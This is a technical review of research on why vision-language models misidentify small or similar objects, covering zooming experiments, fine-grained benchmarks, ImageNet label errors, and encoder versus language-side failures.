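Each of these studies supports its explanation with average scores, which cannot show why a particular answer was wrong. Ge and colleagues tested all four explanations on the same failures, using three open models. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on questions from V*, ZoomBench and TextVQA, and InternVL3-8B on questions from V* and ZoomBench only.

1. The model answers from the whole image, shrunk to a chosen number of pixels. The researchers reconstruct the exact image that the encoder received.
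2. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the same image plus a crop of the target from the original. The benchmark's labels supply the location.
3. The researchers repeat this with a random region of the same size. If the target's crop corrects the answer and the random crop does not, they count the failure as rescued by zooming.
4. For each rescued failure, they keep the first image unchanged and try cheaper second looks, again comparing each with the same operation on a random region.
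5. They assign the failure to the cheapest second look that corrects it when the random version does not.

To exclude lucky guesses, the experiments count a correction on a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the right option a higher probability than all the others combined. The table lists the second looks in order of the computation they require, from least to most.

| Second look | What the model receives | Explanation tested |
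|---|---|---|
| Cached tokens | The region's tokens from the first look, with no new encoding | Unused evidence |
| Isolated region | The shrunken image with its background masked, or the region encoded again at the same small size | Distraction |
| Same pixels enlarged | The region from the shrunken image, spread over more tokens | Too few tokens |
| Native pixels | The region from the original, at the same size as the enlarged one | Lost detail |

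The comparison between the last two crops is the most informative because both have the same dimensions and use the same number of tokens. Any difference in the answers therefore comes from the extra detail.

Zooming in corrected 2,753 wrong answers, counting each combination of question, model and image size separately. The breakdown by cause uses only the 2,202 that came from images with at most half as many pixels as the original.

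### One question, followed through

One V* question is about a purple bag. When the photograph was shrunk to a seventeenth of its original pixel count, or about a quarter of its width and height, the bag and a margin around it covered only 2 by 2 tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered wrongly.

Giving the model those four stored tokens again did not help, and neither did encoding the same small patch as a separate image, although a person can see purple in it. The model answered correctly when the researchers enlarged the patch 8 times per side, so that it covered 16 by 16 tokens. A crop at native resolution also worked, but was unnecessary. Because the colour had survived the shrinking and isolating the patch was not enough, this failure counts as a case of too few tokens.

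Cropping the region from the shrunken image was enough to correct the answer about a dog in another V* photograph, while the spider on the sail required the original, full-resolution pixels. The same model therefore failed for different reasons on different photographs, even though the images had been shrunk by the same amount.

### What corrected the answers

The next table combines the rescued V* and ZoomBench failures from shrunken images. Each cell gives the percentage of these failures that the second look corrected, with the percentage for a random region in brackets.

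| Second look | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached tokens added to the first image | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
| Cached tokens alone | 13 (7) | 21 (14) | 25 (14) |
| Background masked | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
| Region encoded again at the same size | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| Same pixels enlarged | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

The comparison with random regions matters most for the methods that use less compute. Cached tokens alone seem to correct a quarter of InternVL3's failures, but tokens from a random region correct 14%, so more than half of the apparent effect may come from simply changing the input. This is hardly a problem for enlargement.

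When images were shrunk to 1/17 of their original pixel count, enlarging the relevant region of the shrunken image corrected 47 to 73% of the rescued failures, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging a random region corrected 1 to 3%. Correcting roughly half or more of these failures therefore did not require the detail lost in shrinking.

The breakdown changes when the model starts with a larger image. The table groups the corrected failures by which successful second look used the least compute, with percentages averaged over the models. "17×" means 17 or 18 times fewer pixels than the original. Some totals differ slightly from 100% because of rounding.

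| Cheapest fix | V*, 17× | V*, 4× | ZoomBench, 17× | ZoomBench, 4× | TextVQA, 17× | TextVQA, 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached tokens | 13% | 24% | 12% | 23% | 5% | 17% |
| Isolated region | 22% | 29% | 15% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Same pixels enlarged | 42% | 35% | 32% | 29% | 36% | 41% |
| Native pixels | 23% | 12% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 23% |

New pixels were thus necessary for 23 to 50% of the rescued failures at 17 times fewer pixels, and for 12 to 23% at 4 times fewer. The labels are fairly stable, since 95% of the failures on V* and ZoomBench and 99% of those on TextVQA kept the same label when the researchers drew a second set of random regions.

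Each label names the least demanding remedy that worked, which is not always the cause of the failure. Enlargement corrected 65 to 74% of the failures on V* and ZoomBench, but the researchers assigned only 27 to 37% to it, mostly because a less demanding remedy had also worked. When isolating a region and enlarging it both correct an answer, the label goes to the less demanding remedy, but the data do not show whether the model was distracted or had too few tokens. The share for native pixels is less ambiguous because it contains only failures for which none of the less demanding remedies clearly worked.

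### How much enlargement helps

Ge and colleagues also varied the degree of enlargement, starting from the images with the fewest pixels. The table shows the percentage of rescued failures that Qwen3-VL-8B then answered correctly. The table includes only regions small enough to be enlarged 16 times per side.

| Enlargement per side | V*, same pixels | V*, native | ZoomBench, same pixels | ZoomBench, native | TextVQA, same pixels | TextVQA, native |
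|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 22 | 22 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 2× | 37 | 50 | 17 | 34 | 39 | 68 |
| 4× | 62 | 92 | 39 | 80 | 56 | 90 |
| 8× | 82 | 100 | 54 | 96 | 58 | 94 |
| 16× | 82 | 100 | 62 | 99 | 52 | 96 |

Across the three models, object questions benefited from enlargement up to 6 to 12 times per side, or 36 to 144 times as many tokens for the region. Text questions benefited little from enlargement beyond 4 times. In a smaller sample that allowed still larger crops, accuracy on text fell by 16 to 18 points between 8 and 32 times. A likely reason is that a blurred letter could have any of a limited number of shapes, and enlarging it doesn't show which one is right.

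Enlarging a crop can itself correct answers. A crop from the original image reaches its full resolution at about 4 times its size in the model's first view, so enlarging it further adds no detail. Yet going from 4 to 8 times corrected another 8 to 27% of the failures on V* and ZoomBench. Neither crop included the background, so this gain is hard to attribute to reduced distraction. It contradicts the claim by Liu and colleagues that zooming works mainly through cropping and not because the model sees more clearly.

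Even at 17 times fewer pixels, 68 to 94% of the failures needed no new pixels, counting every failure corrected by any second look that takes less compute or by any degree of enlargement. This is probably an overestimate, because the model gets up to 11 attempts at different sizes, and over all of them even random regions corrected 2 to 14% of the failures. A user would also have to know in advance which size works.

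A program could try enlargement first and go back to the original only when the model's confidence is low. Ge and colleagues simulated this rule on V* and ZoomBench at 17 times fewer pixels, fetching native pixels when the model's probability for its own answer was below 90%. The rule kept 81 to 98% of the corrections and fetched native pixels for 36 to 68% of the failures. Someone who has the original at hand has little reason to try enlarging first, because a native crop of the same size uses no more tokens and works at least as well on average. Enlargement is more useful when only a small copy of the picture exists.

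### How the token budget reconciles the explanations

The earlier studies disagree partly because they shrank their images by different amounts. Liu and colleagues let Qwen2.5-VL use up to 16,384 tokens per image, or about 12.8 megapixels, so it received the V* photographs at full size. Zooming therefore could not help by restoring detail lost to shrinking. Ge and colleagues used the same limit for their largest images. Zooming still raised the accuracy of the two Qwen models on V* by 11 to 15 points, and isolating the region was enough to correct most of the failures that zooming corrected.

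When Liu and colleagues reduced the limit to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V* fell from 79.1% to 59.7%. HiDe raised it only to 73.3%, still below the model's score without HiDe at the larger limit. A shortage of tokens and detail had become a larger problem than the background, although HiDe may also have had more trouble finding the target in a smaller image.

The Dragonfly experiment by Thapa and colleagues lies between these extremes. TextVQA photographs have about one megapixel, so shrinking them to 336 by 336 leaves about a ninth of the pixels. Ge and colleagues tested the same reduction on TextVQA and found that enlargement was the simplest fix that worked for nearly half of the rescued failures, while about a third required native pixels. This agrees reasonably well with the Dragonfly experiment, which got most of its gain on TextVQA without new detail.

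The same pattern could arise if different questions failed at different pixel budgets. Ge and colleagues checked this by following 304 cases in which zooming corrected the same model's answer to the same question at both 17 and 4 times fewer pixels. The share that needed native pixels fell from 45% at 17 times fewer pixels to 16% at 4 times fewer. Native pixels stopped being necessary in 93 cases and became necessary in only 5. Across the whole dataset, each halving of the pixel count multiplied the odds of needing native pixels by 1.5 to 1.6, after adjusting for the target's size.

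The unused-evidence explanation is the hardest to place on this scale, because Ge and colleagues tested only a simple form of it. They reused the tokens that enter the language model, whereas Mao and colleagues selected tokens at a middle layer, after these had interacted with the question. On full-size V* images, Mao and colleagues' method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 9.9 points, about two-thirds of the 14.6 points that Ge and colleagues gained by zooming in on the labelled region. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the method added 2.6 points and zooming in added 11.0. The two teams scored answers slightly differently, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that the low shares for cached tokens in the breakdown understate how much usable evidence Qwen2.5-VL already had.

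### Where the results may not apply

In Ge and colleagues' main experiment, the benchmark's labels gave the models the region to zoom in on. When the models had to mark the region themselves on images with 17 times fewer pixels, their boxes covered the target's centre in only 19 to 62% of questions. With these boxes, 33 to 78% of the answers that zooming in on the correct region had fixed remained wrong after every type of second look, including one at native resolution. When the initial image had few pixels, finding the region was therefore a larger obstacle than reading it.

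The breakdown also leaves out failures that zooming does not fix. On ZoomBench at 17 times fewer pixels, the three models answered only 39 to 47% of the questions correctly even with a native crop of the right region. Some of the remaining questions probably required better reasoning or the name of an unfamiliar object, which more pixels would not provide. The percentages above therefore apply only to errors that zooming can correct, not to all errors on small objects.

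Zooming in can also make a correct answer wrong, which happened for 3 to 53 questions in each combination of model, benchmark and image size. On full-size TextVQA images, it made 39 of Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers wrong and corrected only 19 wrong ones. So zooming in by default is a poor rule when the text is already legible.

The experiments tested no frontier models. All three models have seven or eight billion parameters, and their encoders may need more enlargement than those of GPT-6.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. The reduction to 0.2 megapixels, which produced the 17-fold results on V* and ZoomBench, is also larger than most services apply. Older Claude models receive about a tenth of the pixels in a 12-megapixel photo, and newer ones receive about a third.

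The causes probably differ between frontier models too, since GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 benefited from different steps of zooming on the architectural drawings. Researchers could use only part of Ge and colleagues' method on such models. Anyone can give them an enlarged crop, a native crop and a random one, but reusing cached tokens requires access to a model's internals.

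## Benchmark scores on similar categories, and errors in the benchmarks

In tests of confused categories, the model usually has to identify a single object that fills much of the frame. Scores are low when the options are closely related species. Part of the shortfall comes from the tests, because many labels are wrong and the choice of scoring rule can change a score by ten points or more.

### The FG-BMK benchmark

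FG-BMK, which Yu and colleagues published in June 2026, has 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images. The images come from 13 existing collections of labelled photographs, which cover birds, dogs, cars, aircraft, flowers, food, clothes, shop products, skin conditions and other subjects. Each collection has between 11 and 10,000 categories.

A program generated the questions from the labels in three formats: yes or no, multiple choice and short answer. It took the wrong options from the same parent group as the right answer. The wording of the questions matters little. When Yu and colleagues rewrote the bird questions with ten templates, the scores of InternVL3, an open model from 2025, changed by less than two points.

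### From class to species

The clearest results come from CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of birds. InternVL3 answered 99.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when it had to tell a bird from an insect. It scored 90.8% when the options were different genera, such as albatross and gull, and 61.2% when they were species of one genus, such as the black-footed and Laysan albatrosses. On yes-or-no questions about species it scored 62.5%, which is what it would be expected to score if it could answer about a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest.

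GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest models in the study, also became less accurate as the categories narrowed and had trouble with closely related species. The table gives results for four open models on five collections. Each cell shows the multiple-choice score, then the yes-or-no score.

| Collection | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 44.6 / 58.8 | 61.2 / 62.5 | 74.0 / 71.5 | – |
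| Dogs | 68.8 / 77.5 | 93.1 / 92.0 | 96.7 / 94.5 | 96.3 / 92.5 |
| Aircraft | 58.8 / 77.6 | 85.5 / 86.9 | 94.8 / 89.6 | 92.3 / 81.4 |
| Aircraft seen from above | 60.3 / 71.6 | 64.1 / 74.0 | 70.1 / 65.1 | 71.3 / 62.9 |
| Skin conditions | 41.8 / 59.6 | 60.8 / 66.8 | 60.8 / 60.1 | 66.5 / 67.7 |

Qwen2.5-VL's 20-point gap between dogs and birds probably comes more from the incorrect answer choices than from the animals. All dogs belong to one species, so the choices can range from a chihuahua to a Great Dane, while the choices for a bird all come from its own genus. The newer Qwen3-VL did no better than Qwen2.5-VL on dogs or ordinary photographs of aircraft.

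Accuracy also varies widely between species, which an average doesn't show. Yu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 two yes-or-no questions about each bird photograph, one with the right name and one with the name of another bird. It was right nearly 90% of the time for some species and only about 30% for others. A model that always answered yes would score 50%, so 30% suggests that LLaVA-1.5 associated those birds with the wrong names. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash was also uneven across categories.

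### Colour, pattern and shape

To recognize a species, a model has to identify features such as the colour of the throat or the shape of the tail. Yu and colleagues tested these features separately on the bird photographs, using yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice questions that listed every value the collection uses for a feature. The table shows the average accuracy for each type of feature.

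| Feature | InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (16 features, such as throat colour) | 47.4 | 40.4 | 47.2 | 61.2 |
| Pattern (6 features) | 50.1 | 45.1 | 56.1 | 65.0 |
| Shape (bill, tail, wing and whole bird) | 31.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 | 47.2 |
| Bill length | 71.0 | 63.2 | 71.8 | 86.0 |
| Size of the bird | 52.6 | 52.6 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that newer models have improved mostly on pattern and length, and less on colour and shape. The InternVL results fit that conclusion, but Gemini's colour score rose by 14 points between the two versions, as much as its bill length score. Its shape score did not improve.

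The low scores for tail shape should be treated with some caution. The collection has six tail shapes, including forked, notched and fan-shaped, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time, but InternVL3 scored 10.4% and Qwen2.5-VL 5.6%. Scores below chance suggest that the models and the people who labelled the photographs use the words differently. The labellers were crowd workers, not ornithologists, and a perched bird often keeps its tail folded, which can hide the shape.

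The eye colour scores are also suspicious. InternVL3 scored 84.6%, while the generally stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 50.1%. Most birds' eyes look black in photographs, so a model can do well by always answering "black". The bill shape scores look more trustworthy, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better on that question, with 65.7% compared with 37.6% for InternVL3.

### Comparison with specialised classifiers

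A specialised classifier is trained to sort one kind of object and cannot do anything else. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA to answer with a category name, using the same collections as the best published classifiers, and then compared it with them.

| Collection | LLaVA, after training | Specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 95.3% | 98.6% |
| Cars | 90.6% | 97.1% |
| Dogs | 86.5% | 97.3% |
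| Birds | 85.6% | 93.1% |
| Aircraft | 66.2% | 95.4% |

Much of LLaVA-1.5's original difficulty with birds was probably that it did not know the species' names. Before the extra training, it answered 44.6% of the species questions correctly when given answer options. Afterwards, it named 85.6% of the birds without options. This comparison does not show how well a model does without extra training, and LLaVA was already an old model in 2026.

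Training on names closed less of the gap for aircraft. Some of the 100 aircraft models in that collection, such as the Boeing 737-700 and 737-800, differ mainly in fuselage length. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which may remove the windows and doors that would help tell them apart.

### Which wrong name a model gives

The wrong options in FG-BMK are all close in meaning to the right name, so the benchmark cannot show which names a model would choose by itself. An older test, *NEMO* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2024), gives some idea. It contains 450 photographs of 45 kinds of fruit and 450 pictures made with an image generator, which show the fruit in colours it never has, such as a blue mango. GPT-4o named 90.9% of the ordinary fruit correctly but only 56.2% of the recoloured fruit. Two people scored 96.6% and 87.3%.

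Most of the models called a purple guava a pumpkin. Models also called a deep red kumquat a tomato and a bright pink mandarin an apple. Li and colleagues attribute the guava error to the fruit's pumpkin-like shape and the other two to colour. The image generator may have changed more than the colour, since people also did worse on the generated pictures.

For their multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues used the most frequent wrong answers of five models and added some options by hand. The resulting lists mix several kinds of similarity:

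- For a lemon, the wrong options are orange, ball and lime. Orange and lime are close in both looks and meaning, while a ball has only the shape in common.
- For a star fruit they are star, flower and starfish, which are close only in looks.
- For a banana they are apple, orange and papaya. An apple looks nothing like a banana, so this option is close only in meaning.

"Apple" appears in the lists for about two-thirds of the fruits, so the models may also default to a common name when their confidence is low.

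Kisel and colleagues compared the two kinds of similarity more directly on ImageNet. Besides the random options and look-alikes described earlier, they tested options whose names are closest in meaning to the correct category's name, according to the language model BERT. The look-alikes are the categories that EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, most often confuses with the correct one. The table shows accuracy measured against ImageNet's original labels.

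| Model | Random options | Similar names | Categories that EVA-02 confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% |

The models scored 9 to 19 points lower with wrong options taken from EVA-02's confusions than with random ones. This drop was about twice as large as the drop from options with similar names, which suggests that looks matter more than meaning for these categories. But the two effects are hard to separate, because categories that look alike are often close in meaning too. Also, some of the options selected using BERT share only a word with the correct answer. For "lens cap", the options were swimming cap, bottle cap and shower cap, which are easy to rule out.

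Kisel and colleagues found that vision-language models tend to fail on different categories than image classifiers do. Options based on a vision-language model's own errors could therefore lower its score even further than options based on EVA-02's confusions.

Two categories can also look alike but have almost nothing else in common. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025), a paper on detecting errors in CLIP and similar models, gives the example of a lemon and a tennis ball. Comparing the picture with descriptions such as "a sour fruit" can separate them. For flower species, comparing the picture with other pictures may work better.

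### How options and scoring change the result

With random options, a model can score almost 100% even when many of the labels are wrong. Kisel and colleagues used 625 photographs for the options test and later found that the original label was wrong for 88 of them (14%). GPT-4o had still chosen the original label 99.6% of the time. It must have picked the name of something that was not in the picture because the other three options were even further off.

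Answer options can also mislead a model when none of them names the correct object. Li and colleagues replaced the correct fruit among the options with the statement that all other options were incorrect. On ordinary photographs, GPT-4o chose this statement 84.2% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 68.3%. The open model LLaVA-NeXT-110B chose it only 16.2% of the time, below chance.

Free answers avoid these problems, but their scores depend on the program that matches them to the list of categories. Qwen3-VL's free answers on ImageNet scored from 65.7% to 76.7% by the corrected labels, depending on the program's text encoder and its phrasing of the category names. The best format also differs between models. By the same labels, LLaVA-OneVision scored 52.8% when it had to copy a name from the full list of 1,000 categories, 62.8% when the program replaced names outside the list with the nearest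 one on it, and 70.6% with free answers. GPT-4o did better with the list (82.4%) than with free answers (77.6%).

Sending several photographs in one request can also distort scores. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.2% when a request contained ten photographs instead of one. GPT-4o handled ten mixed photographs well, but its score rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when all ten came from the same category, because it tended to give them all the same label.

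A false hint in the question lowers scores more than most changes to the picture do. Yu and colleagues added sentences such as "the bird in the image seems to be a black-footed albatross" when the bird was another species. The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL's scores changed. Caltech-101 contains everyday objects that are easy to tell apart.

| Collection and format | Without the hint | With a false hint |
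|---|---|---|
| Birds, multiple choice | 74.0% | 63.0% |
| Birds, yes or no | 71.5% | 28.7% |
| Caltech-101, multiple choice | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Caltech-101, yes or no | 97.8% | 50.8% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that hints have the most effect when a model recognizes the categories poorly. The multiple-choice scores fit this, since the hint lowered them by 11 points on birds and by almost nothing on everyday objects. But the yes-or-no scores fell by more than 40 points on both. In that format, Qwen2.5-VL seems to accept the user's suggestion even for objects it recognizes well. By comparison, strongly blurring the bird photographs lowered the multiple-choice score by 10 points and the yes-or-no score by 6.

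### New labels for ImageNet

ImageNet's labels date from 2012. Its makers searched the web for each category name, and crowd workers then confirmed that a picture showed the category. The label therefore often reflects the search term rather than the most visible object. Each picture also has only one label, even if it shows several objects.

In March 2026, Kisel and colleagues reported results using their new labels for 625 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's validation set, the part used for testing. Of the 31,250 photographs, 38% had several valid labels, and 4% showed nothing from any ImageNet category. Another 10% had valid labels, but the original label was not one of them.

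*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) followed in August with new labels for all 50,000 photographs. It estimates that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show no ImageNet category. A third of the photographs had more than one valid label. In one error, a sidewinder was labelled as a Saharan horned viper, which looks nearly identical. The team confirmed that the snake was the American species by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

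The table shows accuracy by the old labels, then by the new ones.

| Model | 625 categories | All 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1 → 47.9 | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 → 70.6 | – |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3 → 72.6 | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 → 76.7 | 71.0 → 77.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 → 82.4 | – |
| Gemma 4 | – | 69.5 → 74.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 72.5 → 77.6 |
| EVA-02 (image classifier) | 90.1 → 90.0 | 91.3 → 91.4 |

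The table does not show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 answered freely, while GPT-4o's scores here come from the full-list format, in which it did better.

With the new labels, every vision-language model gained 5 to 11 points, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing. EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's training images, which have the same kind of labels, so it also learned to repeat their mistakes. On photographs whose only valid label differs from the original, EVA-02 gave the new label 26.8% of the time and GPT-4o 38.3%. GPT-4o's gap to EVA-02 on the 625 categories shrank from 13.7 to 7.7 points. On the full set, GPT-5.4's gap shrank less, from 18.8 to 13.7 points.

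The new labels still contain mistakes. Kisel and colleagues' annotators re-examined photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with them, without knowing the source of each suggestion. In about half of these cases, they accepted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. The annotators also saw lists of model predictions beside each picture, which could have biased them towards labels that models tend to predict.

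Other benchmarks have the same problem. Volkov and colleagues took six benchmarks that reuse ImageNet's categories with different pictures, and counted how often GPT-5.4 and an image encoder agreed with each other but not with the label. This happened rarely on ImageNet with corrected labels, but 1.7 to 5.8 times as often on the six benchmarks. From this they estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 pictures in ImageNetV2, one of the six, have wrong labels.

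### How much of the deficit the labels explain

The new labels correct errors, but they also make the test more lenient, because a model now gets credit for naming any valid category in a picture. Kisel and colleagues also count every answer as correct for the 4% of photographs with no valid label. Leaving those photographs out would increase GPT-4o's deficit only slightly, from 7.7 to 8.0 points.

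Photographs with only one valid label, where the old and new labels agree, avoid both complications. On these, GPT-4o scored 86.1% and EVA-02 96.4%. In the later study, GPT-5.4 scored 80.9% and EVA-02 96.9%. Both gaps are large, although this selection somewhat favours EVA-02 because it excludes pictures that EVA-02's training leads it to mislabel.

Some of EVA-02's lead comes from using the whole scene. Volkov and colleagues drew a box around each labelled object and tested the models on crops. On tight crops, EVA-02 fell from 91.4% to 58.0% and Gemma 4 from 75.4% to 59.7%, which put Gemma 4 slightly ahead. When the crops kept as much of the surroundings as possible without including a second labelled object, EVA-02 scored 77.8% and Gemma 4 65.8%. Each of these larger crops has only one right answer, so lenient scoring cannot explain that 12-point gap.

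Neither study provides much evidence about FG-BMK's finding that models confuse closely related species. Kisel and colleagues left most wild animals out of the 625 categories because people without expert training could not label them reliably. Volkov and colleagues included them, but their seven annotators were not wildlife experts either and relied on online references.

ImageNet is also a weak test of whether a model can tell similar species apart. The two studies used the same free-answer method for Qwen3-VL, so subtracting one result from the other gives its score on the 375 categories that the first study left out. By the old labels, it scored about 71% on these, slightly higher than its 69% on the other 625. Many of ImageNet's animals are as easy to tell apart as a flamingo and a goldfinch, and much easier than two albatrosses of the same genus.

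Wrong labels also probably don't explain most of the bird errors in FG-BMK. InternVL3 missed 39% of the species questions, but at most about 7% of the bird collection's labels can be wrong, because the best specialised classifier matches 93.1% of them. This limit would not hold if the classifier had learned the collection's mistakes, as EVA-02 did with ImageNet's.

### The weasel family

One small test with expert labels covers four similar ImageNet categories from the weasel family: weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret. An expert relabelled the photographs and found that nearly all those labelled as black-footed ferrets, an endangered wild species, showed domestic ferrets, so Kisel and colleagues renamed that category. Of the 159 photographs in the test, 47 had the wrong original label.

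The models chose from all 1,000 ImageNet names. GPT-4o scored 64.2% and EVA-02 scored 73.6% with the original labels. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o scored 84.3% and EVA-02 scored 80.5%, so the correction reversed their order. The next table shows the share of each animal's images that the models identified correctly, according to the expert's labels.

| Animal | Photographs | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | EVA-02 |
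|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel | 26 | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| Mink | 40 | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Polecat | 28 | 18% | 4% | 82% |
| Domestic ferret | 65 | 100% | 43% | 60% |
| All photographs | 159 | 84.3% | 50.9% | 80.5% |
| Average of the four animals | – | 78.2% | 50.9% | 85.5% |

GPT-4o leads because there are so many ferrets. If each category counts equally, EVA-02 is ahead by 7 points. GPT-4o recognized every ferret but only 5 of the 28 polecats, so it may have called most polecats ferrets.

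People also find it hard to tell polecats from ferrets. The European polecat is the ancestor of the domestic ferret, the two can interbreed, and people often rely on the surroundings in the picture. But the pictures contain enough information to separate most of them, since SigLIP 2, an image encoder similar to CLIP, recognized 79% of the polecats and 91% of the ferrets. GPT-4o's errors may be partly due to the word "polecat", which can also mean a skunk.

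Correcting the labels raised the share of weasels that GPT-4o recognized from 46% to 100%, so all of its apparent errors on weasels came from wrong labels. The share of polecats it recognized rose only from 10% to 18%.

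## What the model encodes and what it says

In the weasel-family test, the photographs held enough information to identify most of the polecats, but the test could not show at which stage GPT-4o lost that information. A vision-language model can confuse two categories because its vision encoder gives both nearly the same features, or because its language model does not connect the different features to different names. A better encoder would help in the first case, and training that links features to names would help in the second. Researchers study these causes mostly in open models, whose internal features they can record.

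### Pairs that CLIP treats as alike

The best-known evidence that the encoder is at fault comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). Tong, Liu and colleagues searched for pairs of images to which CLIP gives similar features but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, gives different ones. For each pair, they wrote a question about the difference they saw. These questions make up the MMVP benchmark, in which a model earns a point only if it answers correctly for both images. All the models they tested, including GPT-4V, had trouble with these simple questions.

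The team picked image pairs that CLIP encodes similarly, so an encoder failure is likely in models that contain CLIP, but the pairs cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are. CLIP also summarizes each image in one list of numbers, whereas a model such as LLaVA receives separate features for every patch. Two images can therefore have similar summaries and still differ in the patches relevant to a question.

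### Missing links between features and names

Zhang, Unell and colleagues found strong evidence in the same year that the errors arise on the language side. They compared ten vision-language models with CLIP on four labelled photo datasets. On ImageNet, the best vision-language model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 60.6% when the question listed every class name. LLaVA-1.5 scored 22.8% with free-form answers, while the version of CLIP inside LLaVA scored 74.8% by itself. The team then tested possible causes one at a time, mainly on the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

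Rewording the question changed the ImageNet score by about three points at most. LLaVA trailed CLIP by 46 points with 100 options and by 6 points with two. But CLIP almost never erred with two options, so LLaVA still made about 24 times as many errors.

A free answer can also fail because the model words it differently from the label. To rule this out, the team calculated how probable the model found each of the 1,000 names and took the most probable one, which raised the score to 35.3%. They then corrected for names that the model favours whatever the picture shows:

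score = t × p(name given image and question) + (1 − t) × p(name given question alone)

When t is above 1, the formula penalizes names that are probable without the image. This penalty gave LLaVA-1.5 its best ImageNet score, 47.6%, but a linear probe on the language model's last layer reached 77.1%.

| Method | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, free answer | 22.8% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
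| LLaVA-1.5, corrected probabilities | 47.6% | 26.8% | 48.8% | 85.6% |
| Linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's last layer | 77.1% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 97.3% |
| CLIP alone, matching names | 74.8% | 76.0% | 77.5% | 95.8% |
| CLIP with a trained linear classifier | 85.2% | 98.6% | 91.5% | 97.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 after training its connector | 85.7% | 97.6% | 90.4% | 97.5% |

The zero for cars comes mostly from the scoring, which required a reply to contain the car's full name in that collection, including the body style and year.

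The probe shows that most of the information needed to separate the categories was still present in the last layer. The 30-point gap between the probe and LLaVA's answers overstates the failure, because only the probe was trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP's name matching is a fairer comparison, since it uses none of those labels. It still beat LLaVA's best result by 27 points, so LLaVA had lost some of CLIP's links between features and names. When LLaVA was trained on the labels too, its answers beat the probe, even though only the connector between its encoder and language model was updated.

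A probe does not always need many labels. *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) found that features from inside generative models work well for classification with only a few labeled examples, although the models perform worse than CLIP when they answer directly.

To find out why the links were missing, Zhang, Unell and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet name occurred in LLaVA-1.5's training data. The model recognized 82.7% of the pictures when the name occurred more than 10,000 times and 3.0% when it occurred fewer than ten times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. This does not seem to be because common things are easier to see, since CLIP's accuracy on the same categories did not follow these counts and the correlation disappeared once the team trained LLaVA on ImageNet. The 3.0% is probably somewhat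 too low, because rare names tend to be more specific and a reply of "terrier" for a Norfolk terrier counted as wrong.

The training text can be a caption that mentions the category rather than a bare label. After training on such captions, LLaVA named 92.0% of the flowers and 85.4% of the cars, only about five points less than after training on the names alone.

When a model can't name what is in a picture, it also can't use what it knows about it. The team had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from the Wikipedia pages of ImageNet's categories. One question shows a guinea pig and asks where the animal comes from. They kept only questions that GPT-4 answered correctly when told the name, but it answered only 61.2% of these correctly from the pictures. Training LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet labels together with its original data raised its score by 11.8 points to 49.8%. Training on the labels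 alone lowered the score to 30.6%, because the model lost some of its other abilities.

### Concepts removed from training

Counting names gives only a correlation. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues measured the effect of removing names from the training data. They trained LLaVA-1.5 with an encoder that had been trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, without captions. They deleted every image-text pair whose text mentioned a chosen concept or whose image probably showed it. They removed 15 concepts this way, including zebra, pizza and umbrella, with five removed in each of three training runs.

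The encoder could classify all 15 missing concepts, and the language model could still explain what a zebra is. Together they detected these concepts in only 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. One reply described a zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe". Information about the stripes had reached the language model, but it could not connect that combination of features to the right name.

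Even 21.5% may be too high. In an early run, the filter missed about 20 examples that spelled "tooth brush" as two words, and the model then detected toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter roughly halved the scores. A few paired examples may therefore be enough to create a link.

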